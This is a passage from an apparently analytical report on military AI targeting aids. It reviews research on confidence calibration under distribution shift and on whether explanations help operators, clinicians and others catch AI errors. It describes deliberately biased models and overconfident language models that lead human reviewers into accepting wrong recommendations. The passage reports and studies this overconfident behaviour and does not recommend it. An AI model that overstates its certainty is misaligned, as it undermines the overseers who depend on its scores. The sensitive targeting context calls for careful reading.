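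A force can also change the base rate without altering the software, for example by extending a system's use from a front line, where most vehicles are military, to a city behind it. The same arithmetic shows why independent verification helps. If a second check has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a flag that passes both is right about 77 percent of the time, even when 1 case in 100 is a target. If the second check uses the same imagery as the detector, their mistakes are probably related and the gain will be smaller.

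### When the images change too

Ovadia and colleagues measured how calibration changes when the inputs change. They distorted two sets of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also used records of online advertisements, in which software predicts from 39 recorded features whether a user will click. They replaced more and more of the categories in these records with random ones, to imitate categories appearing and disappearing over time. The advertising test is the closest of the three to software that scores people from stored data.

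The table gives the expected calibration error in percent. The "typical" rows show the median across the changed versions, and the "bad" rows show the level that a quarter of them exceeded. Each ensemble averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks.

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, typical | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Small photographs, bad | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
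| Larger photographs, typical | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Larger photographs, bad | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Advertising records, typical | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Advertising records, bad | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on photographs, but much less as the distortion grew. Ensembles did better under distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. On the advertising records, temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the scores uncorrected, and ensembles didn't help. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits received images that contained no digits, and most methods still gave its predictions high confidence scores.

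Later work has improved the methods but has not removed the cause. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) explains that the usual corrections depend on the new data resembling the old. Some newer corrections learn from data gathered in the new setting, but *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) says these are of limited use when nobody knows in advance what will change. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method has lower calibration error than most competing methods at every strength of distortion on the standard sets of small photographs. That is encouraging for blur and similar damage, but a new sensor or an unfamiliar landscape is harder for a developer to simulate.

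There is little evidence from military targets. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the usual corrections on the MSTAR radar images. Two of them, which replace each score with a value learned from past results, gave little improvement or made the scores worse. The same two had usually helped in the tests by Guo and colleagues. According to the 2025 study, viewing direction, background and clutter all complicate calibration on radar images, especially when the training set is small.

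High accuracy on a benchmark is no substitute for testing confidence scores. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports that a vision-language model identified MSTAR vehicles with about 98 percent accuracy at best, but warns that the best version often does worse on new data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured such a drop on a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. A network trained on two simple kinds of terrain identified 96.8 percent of the vehicles in other images from the same scenes, but only 22.8 percent among factories, city streets and woodland. A network pretrained on radar images did worse, at 16.8 percent.

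Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar looked down while keeping the amount of training data constant. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The Air Force program, which went from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one, apparently had the same kind of problem.

The most worrying experiment simulated a reference library with gaps. The network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but its images of the other 10 types were all from 45 degrees away. It mislabeled 89.5 percent of the images of those 10 types as one of the 30 familiar types and identified only 9 percent correctly. It was right about the familiar types 69 percent of the time, so a user who checked only those would have thought it fairly competent at that angle. Shaya calls the result a "confident identification"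 of the wrong vehicle, but the experiments counted labels and did not measure confidence scores, so it is unknown how high the scores were. If they had stayed near 97 percent when the scene changed, the calibration error would have been about 74 points.

### Confidence in words

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in at least two ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or they can ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply to that question the same way it generated the answer, and the reply may not match the probabilities.

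*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* also tested its method on a language model, Llama3-8B. It trained the model further on one set of science questions, tested it on three others, and reports that the method limited calibration error. This result may not carry over to target recommendations, because exam questions have agreed answers and the new question sets resembled the old one more than a city resembles a military training range.

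The closest test for targets in images is *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026). It compared six ways of obtaining a confidence estimate from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, on 500 artificial targets such as striped red triangles. One of the six gave both the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of false confidence. The displayed confidence score can therefore depend on how the developer obtains it, even if the model and image stay the same.

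Earlier, *AutoTrust* (2024) asked several models questions about road scenes and followed each answer with "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" GPT-4o-mini had the highest over-confidence ratio, about 45 percent on average, while most others were near 30 percent. One driving model had a ratio of almost zero because it expressed doubt about nearly everything, and an operator would soon learn to ignore such doubts. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the driving model's result still shows the problem with rules that penalise only overconfidence.

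### Kinds of doubt that one score hides

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the case itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and which more data can reduce. A blurred image of a vehicle that could be a launcher or a lorry creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a sharp image of a vehicle type that was missing from the training set creates epistemic uncertainty.

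An ensemble of networks can show whether uncertainty comes from the image or from the training. Suppose five networks classify a vehicle and each gives "launcher" 59 percent. The image is probably ambiguous, and a better image should help. Now suppose three of the networks give 95 percent and two give 5 percent. The average is still 59 percent, so a screen that shows only the average would look the same. But this time the networks disagree because their training did not determine the answer, and the operator would do better to ask someone who knows the vehicle.

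*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* uses this kind of disagreement to detect radar images that an attacker has manipulated. Its software classifies the same image many times with randomly varied network weights and measures how much the results differ. Manipulated images tend to produce more disagreement, so the software flags any image above a set threshold as suspicious. The method can miss errors when networks trained on the same images have all learned the same irrelevant cue, such as the ground under the vehicles, and agree on a wrong answer.

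Neither measure captures the uncertainty that comes from old data. If a photograph from March clearly shows a launcher, the classifier may give it 98 percent. That score may be right about the photograph, but it doesn't cover whether the launcher is still there in September. Missing data causes the same problem, since a classifier that uses only imagery cannot lower its score to account for a phone call that nobody intercepted. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, add that sensor locations or enemy deception may skew the available data. For example, a decoy can get a high score because the enemy built it to look like a real target.

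### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have long dealt with this problem in written reports. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which underlies Voss's comparison between a flag and an analyst's report. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), separates two things that a confidence score combines.

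Likelihood is the chance that an event or development will occur. Analysts must express it with fixed terms in seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). A score of 90 percent would be "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). In the directive, confidence means how good the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. They should also state the causes of uncertainty, such as the type, age and amount of information, and acknowledge significant contrary information.

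For the office building in the earlier example, a display of this kind might read: "Likely a command post. Low confidence: the newest image is six months old, and one report places a clinic on the ground floor." Unlike "70 percent", this would show the operator what to check.

The agencies' own experience is a reason for caution. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, concluded that separating likelihood from confidence had not ended the confusion. Agencies agreed on three levels of confidence but disagreed on how to assign them, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". Senior readers also struggled to understand what the levels meant. The paper points out that the two judgements cannot be wholly independent, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then report low confidence in that estimate.

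The same objection applies to a screen that shows "95 percent, low confidence", because the 95 percent should be lower if the evidence behind it is poor. But a classifier often can't lower its score to account for old imagery or an unusual viewing angle, so a separate warning is better than none. That warning would leave less room for argument if it gave plain facts, such as the age of the newest image, instead of a word like "moderate".

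### What a rule would have to specify

A rule that only required a confidence score could easily be met with a softmax output that nobody had checked. For the score to be meaningful, the rule would first have to define which claim the score refers to. "This image shows a launcher", "there is a launcher here now" and "this is a lawful target" are different claims, and a classifier's score covers at most the first.

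The rule would also have to specify who decides whether a flag was right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats ambiguous labels as a neglected source of calibration error. After a strike on a damaged building, for example, analysts may well disagree about what the building was. If a force counted everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless proven otherwise, its software would look very well calibrated. Testers would also need to check a sample of rejected recommendations and unflagged cases, because strikes provide outcomes only for the flags that operators accepted.

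The test cases should resemble the field in terrain, sensor, viewing angle and base rate, and the supplier should state each of these. Testers should also avoid putting near-copies of the same scene in both the training and test data. Shaya avoids random splits because two images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates.

Test reports should give results for each type of target at the scores where operators act, along with the number of cases. An average over all score bands can hide a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy in one of them. The number of cases matters because small samples leave the true rate uncertain. If 150 of 200 flags were right, the true rate probably lies between 69 and 81 percent, but if 15 of 20 were right, it could be from about 51 to 91 percent. A rule that sets a maximum gap therefore also needs to set a minimum number of cases.

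Finally, the rule would have to state when the software must not show a confidence score. Shaya suggests comparing each image's angle with the nearest angle in the reference library for every candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This doesn't require a better network, because the system already records the angle. Developers could set similar limits for the season, the region and the age of the data. Probasco, Toner and colleagues recommend regularly certifying the units that use such software and sharing their performance figures with data scientists, which would give the testers results from the field. A software update should trigger a new test, as it should for explanations.

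Requirements like these would leave many flags without a percentage, especially early in a war, when a force has few outcomes to count. Suppliers may object that a rough estimate would help operators more than no estimate, but that depends on how rough it is. In the Air Force test, a display that followed such a rule would have shown "no tested accuracy at this angle" instead of 90 percent.

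## Experiments on explanations and confidence in civilian tasks

An accurate confidence score or a faithful explanation prevents a mistake only if it changes what the person reading it does. Researchers have tested whether this happens in tasks involving hotel reviews, apartment prices, chest X-rays and mazes. In the usual design, all participants get the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and randomly chosen participants also get explanations or confidence scores. Researchers can then compare how often each group accepts right recommendations ($h$) and rejects wrong ones ($d$), although many publish only overall accuracy.

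### When the software is better than the person

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when software explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the software alone had outperformed the people it was advising. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with explained advice, while the software alone was right 87 percent of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the software more often will raise their accuracy, even if it teaches them nothing. The explanations in the invented example of 100 recommendations worked the same way.

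*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, according to its limitations section. Such an experiment can measure $h$ but not $d$, which requires wrong recommendations.

Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which people and software were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants were online workers, roughly 100 to a condition. Two tasks asked whether a review of a beer or a book was mostly positive, and the third used logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam. The software was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the exam questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the software's recommendation with a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words. For the exam questions,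 one of the researchers wrote a short argument for whichever answer the software recommended, even when it was wrong.

On the beer reviews, participants were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent with the recommendation and score, compared with 84 percent for the software alone. Adding an explanation left participants at 88 percent, a difference well within chance. On both the beer reviews and the exam questions, explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

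In the book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy on the software's mistakes by about 5 percent compared with the score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to see, so participants soon learned to distrust the software. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of the book group described mostly ignoring it, compared with 11 percent of the exam group. This exception suggests that the harm from explanations depends on how easily people could have spotted the error without help.

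Participants found the software's assistance more useful when it came with explanations, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate on either task. On the beer reviews, 70 percent rated the assistance useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57 percent when it came with only a score. On the exam questions, the figures were 63 and 45 percent. Among the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, only 17, about 5 percent, mentioned using the explanation to check the software's reasoning, while more used the highlighted words to read faster.

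The researchers also tried explaining both possible labels when the software's confidence was low, so that an uncertain "positive" also came with the most negative sentence in the review. People agreed with the software less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The display did more to make people doubt a recommendation than to help them find the right answer.

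### Readable models and missed mistakes

The highlighted words in Bansal's experiments came from LIME, which only approximates the model behind the recommendation. Rudin's case for readable models implies that people would do better if they could see the model's actual calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018).

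Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some saw the formula. Its shortest version added a fixed amount per square foot and \$350,000 per bathroom. Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom.

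Seeing the short formula helped people predict the price it would give an apartment. It did not make them follow the formula more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model made its largest error, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who could not ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

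The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red notice when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The notice made people correct the price more, and showing the formula no longer did significant harm. The harm was also absent in the third experiment, in which people gave their own estimate first.

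Like a line such as "Newest image: six months old", the notice states a fact about the case and leaves out the model's reasoning, so the result is encouraging for the data-quality feedback in the HALO Act. But the researchers chose the odd apartments themselves, and the notice appeared on only two of the eight apartments that participants priced. A targeting system would have to detect the odd cases itself, and operators would see many more warnings, some of them false alarms.

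In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the short, visible formula a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in a longer, hidden one, but their own price estimates followed both equally closely. This shows why questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

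### Scores that people heed without deciding better

Bansal's experiments had no group that saw a recommendation without a score, so they cannot show what the score contributed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, included such a group. Their 72 online participants guessed from census records whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. Each participant made a guess, saw the software's output, and then submitted either their own answer or the software's. The confidence score appeared as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, and the researchers had checked that the scores matched the actual success rates.

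When the software was more than 80 percent confident, people who saw its confidence score switched to its answer more often than those who did not. When it was less than 60 percent confident, they seemed to switch slightly less often. People who did not see the scores trusted the software about equally whether it was nearly certain or almost guessing.

None of this made them more accurate. In this test the software was right 75 percent of the time, and participants working alone were right 65 percent of the time. Records that were hard for the software were hard for people too, and people did worse than the software at every level of confidence. When participants rejected a doubtful answer, their own answer was therefore slightly less accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a confidence score improves decisions only when the person knows something the software does not.

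That condition matters for targeting because a low score may correctly lead an operator to doubt a flag, but the operator cannot settle that doubt with only the same blurred image. Participants in the experiment had to choose one of two answers, but an operator can usually also wait or ask for another look. The study may therefore understate how much a well-calibrated score could help people who can gather more evidence when in doubt.

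Zhang and colleagues then gave nine more people a bar chart of Shapley values for each prediction, without a score. They hoped a chart with no dominant bar would discourage people from relying on an uncertain prediction. The charts had no visible effect. Participants switched at much the same rate whatever the software's confidence, as did people with no extra information, and their accuracy was, if anything, lower. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, so the evidence against feature charts has to come mostly from larger studies.

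*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that participants with software advice were slightly more confident in their own answers than participants without it, but it found no evidence that explanations raised their confidence further. Whether an explanation inflates confidence seems to depend on the kind of explanation and the task, so the common worry that any explanation will do so is too simple.

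### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Online workers judging beer reviews have little in common with a trained officer looking at an image. A closer comparison is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read the histories, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause in each case.

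Each clinician assessed two patients without software, six with a model's prediction, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw a heatmap over the X-ray. For the biased models, these heatmaps marked irrelevant areas. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, but not the lungs.

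Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without software. The table shows the change from that level, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Compared with using no software, the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points without heatmaps and by about nine points with them. The difference was too small for the researchers to treat as a real effect. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, the share of healthy cases that clinicians correctly cleared. The biased models led them to diagnose diseases that patients did not have (false positives).

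This is the most damaging result for the argument that a faithful explanation lets a professional catch a bad model. A heatmap that marks the spine when the question is about the lungs gives the same kind of warning as one that marked the dirt track under a supposed missile launcher would. The researchers made the warning as obvious as they could, and the readers were experts on the images, but most of the harm remained. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what the heatmap means and what a heatmap is. A clinician who thinks the bright patch means "look here", rather than "this is why the software said pneumonia", has no reason to object.

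The study is limited because it was an online survey with no patient at risk, and its participants were younger than clinicians on average. The table also compares good and bad models, whereas $h$ and $d$ concern individual right and wrong recommendations, and even a biased model is sometimes right.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result among specialists. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the software's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies, or 15.7 percent of those covered, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, people without medical expertise understood, trusted and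 liked explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the software to change its label. Those ratings do not show whether they would have caught a wrong label.

Sleep medicine offers a more favourable case. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers to mark brief disruptions of sleep in about twelve hours of recordings each. The developers had set the software to miss few disruptions, so it raised false alarms that the scorers had to remove, much as operators must identify and reject civilians when a targeting system's threshold is loose. The scorers worked alone, with only the software's markings, or with a transparent version that also displayed its confidence, its threshold and the signals that had contributed most. They used the software either from the start or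 to check their work after a first pass.

When scorers used the software as a later check, the transparent version improved their identification of individual disruptions by a median of about 30 percent over the markings alone. Checking later took longer than having help from the start, which most scorers preferred. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The result deserves attention because professionals did their own work with the kind of data they normally use. But only eight people took part, and the display combined reasons with confidence scores, so it is unclear which helped. Scorers were also judged against the same clinical standard that the developers had used to train the software. This favors scorers who agree with the software, and any mistake it had learned from that standard would have counted as correct.

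### Explanations that make checking cheap

These results may differ because explanations vary in how much work they save the reader. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reason that people weigh the effort of checking against the chance of being wrong. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many will accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce blind acceptance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

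They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from simulated software that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small mazes, which they could solve at a glance, and no clear difference in medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 cells, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the recommendation, and they were more accurate overall. The explanation improved error detection here without people being forced to think first.

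Two further studies varied how easy the explanation was to use. When the software described the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and they accepted as many wrong exits as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. That version had only 15 participants, with about three wrong recommendations each, so the true rate could still be several percent. In a fourth study with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent made people accept fewer wrong exits, with or without the highlighted path.

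Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, generalise this, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They draw a comparison with computer science problems that are very hard to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution, such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The highlighted path corresponds to the supplied solution, but a list of influential features doesn't, because it describes how the software reached its answer without letting the reader test whether the answer is right.

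Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that people and software together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Results | Together better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but showing only the recommendation and score did so too |

The five successes include the mazes, and the trivia questions for which the software showed the relevant passage from a source. The other 24 include predictions of reoffending, income, loan defaults and fake reviews, most of which came with lists or highlights of important features.

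The split is almost too clean, and there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. They also count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had listed it among the studies in which the software would have done better alone. Complementary performance also differs from error detection, because a group can beat the software overall while still missing most of its mistakes.

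Their account also conflicts with the usual reason for demanding faithful explanations. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, though useful to engineers looking for faults in a model. If a dirt track misleads the software, an enlarged picture of what the software labels as launch tubes would be an unfaithful explanation. It may still be more useful than a faithful heatmap of the track, because an operator can see that the tubes are drainpipes. This account fits Jabbour's clinicians well, since they had faithful heatmaps and made little use of them.

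But an unfaithful picture can also be convincing. If the pipes look exactly like launch tubes, the operator will accept the recommendation, while a heatmap of the track would at least give an attentive person a reason to stop. Checkable evidence helps only when the reader can tell good evidence from bad, as in the maze, where anyone can see the wall on the screen.

Target recommendations differ in how far they allow this kind of checking. Someone with a good picture and knowledge of vehicles can fairly easily verify whether an image shows a tank or a bus. Verifying whether a person belongs to an armed group is much harder. If a display attributes 45 points to "calls with a known member", an analyst cannot verify that from the display alone. Links to the recordings would let the analyst check whether the calls took place and what the callers talked about, but that would verify only the input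 to the score, not whether the person is a member of the group. Fok and Weld accept that some problems have no verifiable answer, and they would not expect any explanation to help much with those.

An error in an AI's explanation also doesn't prove that its recommendation is wrong. As Fok and Weld note, a path in a maze that crosses a wall does not rule out a legal path to the same exit. Similarly, if an operator discovers that a key intercept was mistranslated, the building may still be a command post. The sensible response is to look for other evidence, which takes time and often a second source.

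### Pooled results and a recent test with drones

Reviews that combine many experiments broadly agree with the individual studies. Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled the experiments available in 2022 and found that people did better with explained recommendations than with no help, but no better than with recommendations alone. A larger 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and software together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the software at the task, and to worsen results when the software was better. Showing explanations or confidence made no reliable difference. A 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, and that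 both highly technical and overly simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust.

These averages are useful evidence against the claim that explanations generally improve decisions. They are weaker evidence about error detection, because most of the pooled figures measure overall performance, which can hide opposite changes in $h$ and $d$.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) separates the two better than most experiments, and its subject is closer to military work. In the study, 57 people reviewed alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. All had some experience of AI, but they did not need experience as drone operators. A third saw only the software's verdict. Another third could open a dashboard with Shapley values, charts of how each feature affected the result, examples of what would have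 changed the verdict, and a tool for trying out changes. The rest could get the same information by asking a chat assistant built on Llama 3.1, an open language model.

All participants reviewed the same 20 alerts, and the software was right about 14 of them. The researchers made its confidence scores unrelated to its correctness so that participants could not simply follow the high scores. Each person made a judgement before using the interface and another afterwards.

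| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Took up right advice after a wrong first judgement | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgement against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces raised overall accuracy, to 71 percent with the chat assistant and 74 percent with the dashboard. But someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have been right 70 percent of the time.

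The published averages also allow a rough estimate of error detection, using the earlier formula for overall accuracy, $A = p\,h + (1-p)\,d$, with $p = 0.7$. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the share of final judgements that agree with the software is

$$G = p\,h + (1-p)(1-d),$$

and subtracting this from $A$ and rearranging gives

$$d = \frac12 + \frac{A-G}{2(1-p)}.$$

For people who saw only the verdict, the estimated share of wrong verdicts they rejected is $0.5 + (0.62-0.74)/0.6 = 0.30$. It is also 0.30 with the dashboard, and it falls to 0.20 with the chat assistant. People accepted about 76 percent of right verdicts without an interface and about 93 percent with either one. On this estimate, all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more right verdicts.

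The dashboard's effect looks worse in the table, where the share of people who kept a correct first judgement fell by half, but that measure leaves out the mistakes people missed at first. The dashboard may have led some participants to drop a justified doubt and others to notice an error they had overlooked, or the groups may have differed from the start, since each had only 19 members. The estimates of $d$ would also be inaccurate if participants had to name the type of attack instead of accepting or rejecting the verdict.

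Participants rated the chat assistant slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). It was easier to use, but people also gave up correct judgements most often when using it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary makes it easy to accept the advice without looking at the raw data. Fok and Weld's account would predict much the same, since the assistant put its prose between the reader and the evidence. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB plan a chat assistant that helps to identify targets, and it should therefore have to pass a test of this kind before anyone uses it.

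### What carries over to targeting

Most of these participants were online workers earning a few dollars, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes fields. A trained officer deciding on a strike might read an explanation more critically than someone sorting beer reviews.

The maze experiments give some support to the hope that higher stakes will make operators check more, because people checked more when a correct answer was worth more to them. But an operator may feel the consequences of rejecting a correct recommendation more than those of accepting a wrong one, which often stay unknown. Higher stakes could then make operators accept more recommendations.

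Heatmaps added little or nothing for Jabbour's clinicians or the neurosurgeons, though both groups knew their images well. Kraft and colleagues cite earlier work in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. That supports Wood's prediction that experience matters more than reasons, but it goes against the further prediction that explanations would most harm people with little training. However, the benefit was for diagnosis in general and may not hold for cases where the software was wrong.

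Feedback is a larger difference between these experiments and the field. Bansal's and Zhang's participants learned after every answer whether they and the software had been right, which is how the people judging book reviews came to distrust the software. Operators seldom get such quick or reliable corrections, so they would probably be worse at catching errors than the participants were.

The error rates in these experiments, where the software was wrong in roughly 15 to 35 percent of cases, also differ from those in targeting. Where real targets are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, while a detector that has been right for months may make a mistake only once in several hundred cases. Neither situation was tested, and people may behave quite differently during a long run of correct recommendations.

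Of these results, the heatmap one probably transfers best to images of targets. The display is the same, the reader is a professional interpreting a picture, and the error comes from the same kind of irrelevant cue that caused errors in the radar networks trained on MSTAR. The maze result transfers least directly, because operators can rarely see an error in a recommendation as easily as they can see a wall blocking a path in a maze.

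Participants also had fewer options than an operator would. They had to answer at once, so doubting the software helped only if they could do better than it with the same information. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which allowing for realistic options, such as passing a case to a senior expert, could change the conclusion about whether explanations were useful. An analyst who distrusts a flag can often request a new image, and an experiment that offered this option could measure whether a display prompts people to request one for the right flags.

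## Experiments with military identification tasks

Researchers have also run experiments in which people use advice from software to look for camouflaged soldiers, tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, or direct unmanned vehicles. These tasks are closer to targeting than mazes or beer reviews, although many of the participants were students or members of the public. Most of the experiments gave people general information about the software, such as how often it is right or how thoroughly its makers have tested it. Few gave reasons for a particular recommendation, which the Gillibrand bill would make available to commanders.

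### Telling people how good the aid is

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. The students decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted.

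Explaining the aid's weaknesses seems to have given the students an excuse for its mistakes instead of making them more careful. An unexplained mistake makes the aid seem broken, while an explained one looks like an understandable exception. The extra reliance was useful when the aid was better than the students, because it reduced algorithm aversion, but when the aid was worse, the same explanation encouraged them to follow it into error. An armed force that briefs operators on the known failure modes of its targeting software should therefore check whether they use the briefing to find errors or to excuse them.

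Other experiments gave people a number. A combat identification aid helps a soldier avoid shooting comrades. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. How readily the soldier should fire at an "unknown" depends on how many of them are enemies. If that share is $r$, and shooting a friend is $c$ times as bad as sparing an enemy, the soldier should fire only if what they see is more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by a factor greater than

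$$\frac{c\,(1-r)}{r}.$$

With $c=5$, the factor is 2.5 if two thirds of the unknowns are enemies and 1.25 if four fifths are, so much weaker visual evidence is enough in the second case. A soldier who does not know $r$ has to guess how strong the evidence must be.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, compared people who knew the aid's reliability with people who did not. When the reliability changed, those who knew it more appropriately adjusted how readily they called a figure an enemy. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, compared formats for showing reliability on the display itself, because the format can affect whether people use the information.

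These results support disclosing a system's tested track record, which Wood would give an operator instead of reasons. But a single figure for the whole system only changes how willing a soldier is to fire at any "unknown". It can make the soldier more reluctant, which protects more friends but also spares more enemies, and it doesn't help the soldier tell which unknowns are friends. For target recommendations, a low reliability figure should likewise raise error detection $d$ and lower the acceptance of right recommendations $h$. To improve both, the operator needs information that differs between right and wrong recommendations.

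Participants in such simulations usually sit at a computer. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a rare exception, in which twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles in live scenarios while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their combat identification system was either always right or right 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects. The study indicates that the aid's accuracy also matters when soldiers fire real weapons, but it was small and did not test explanations.

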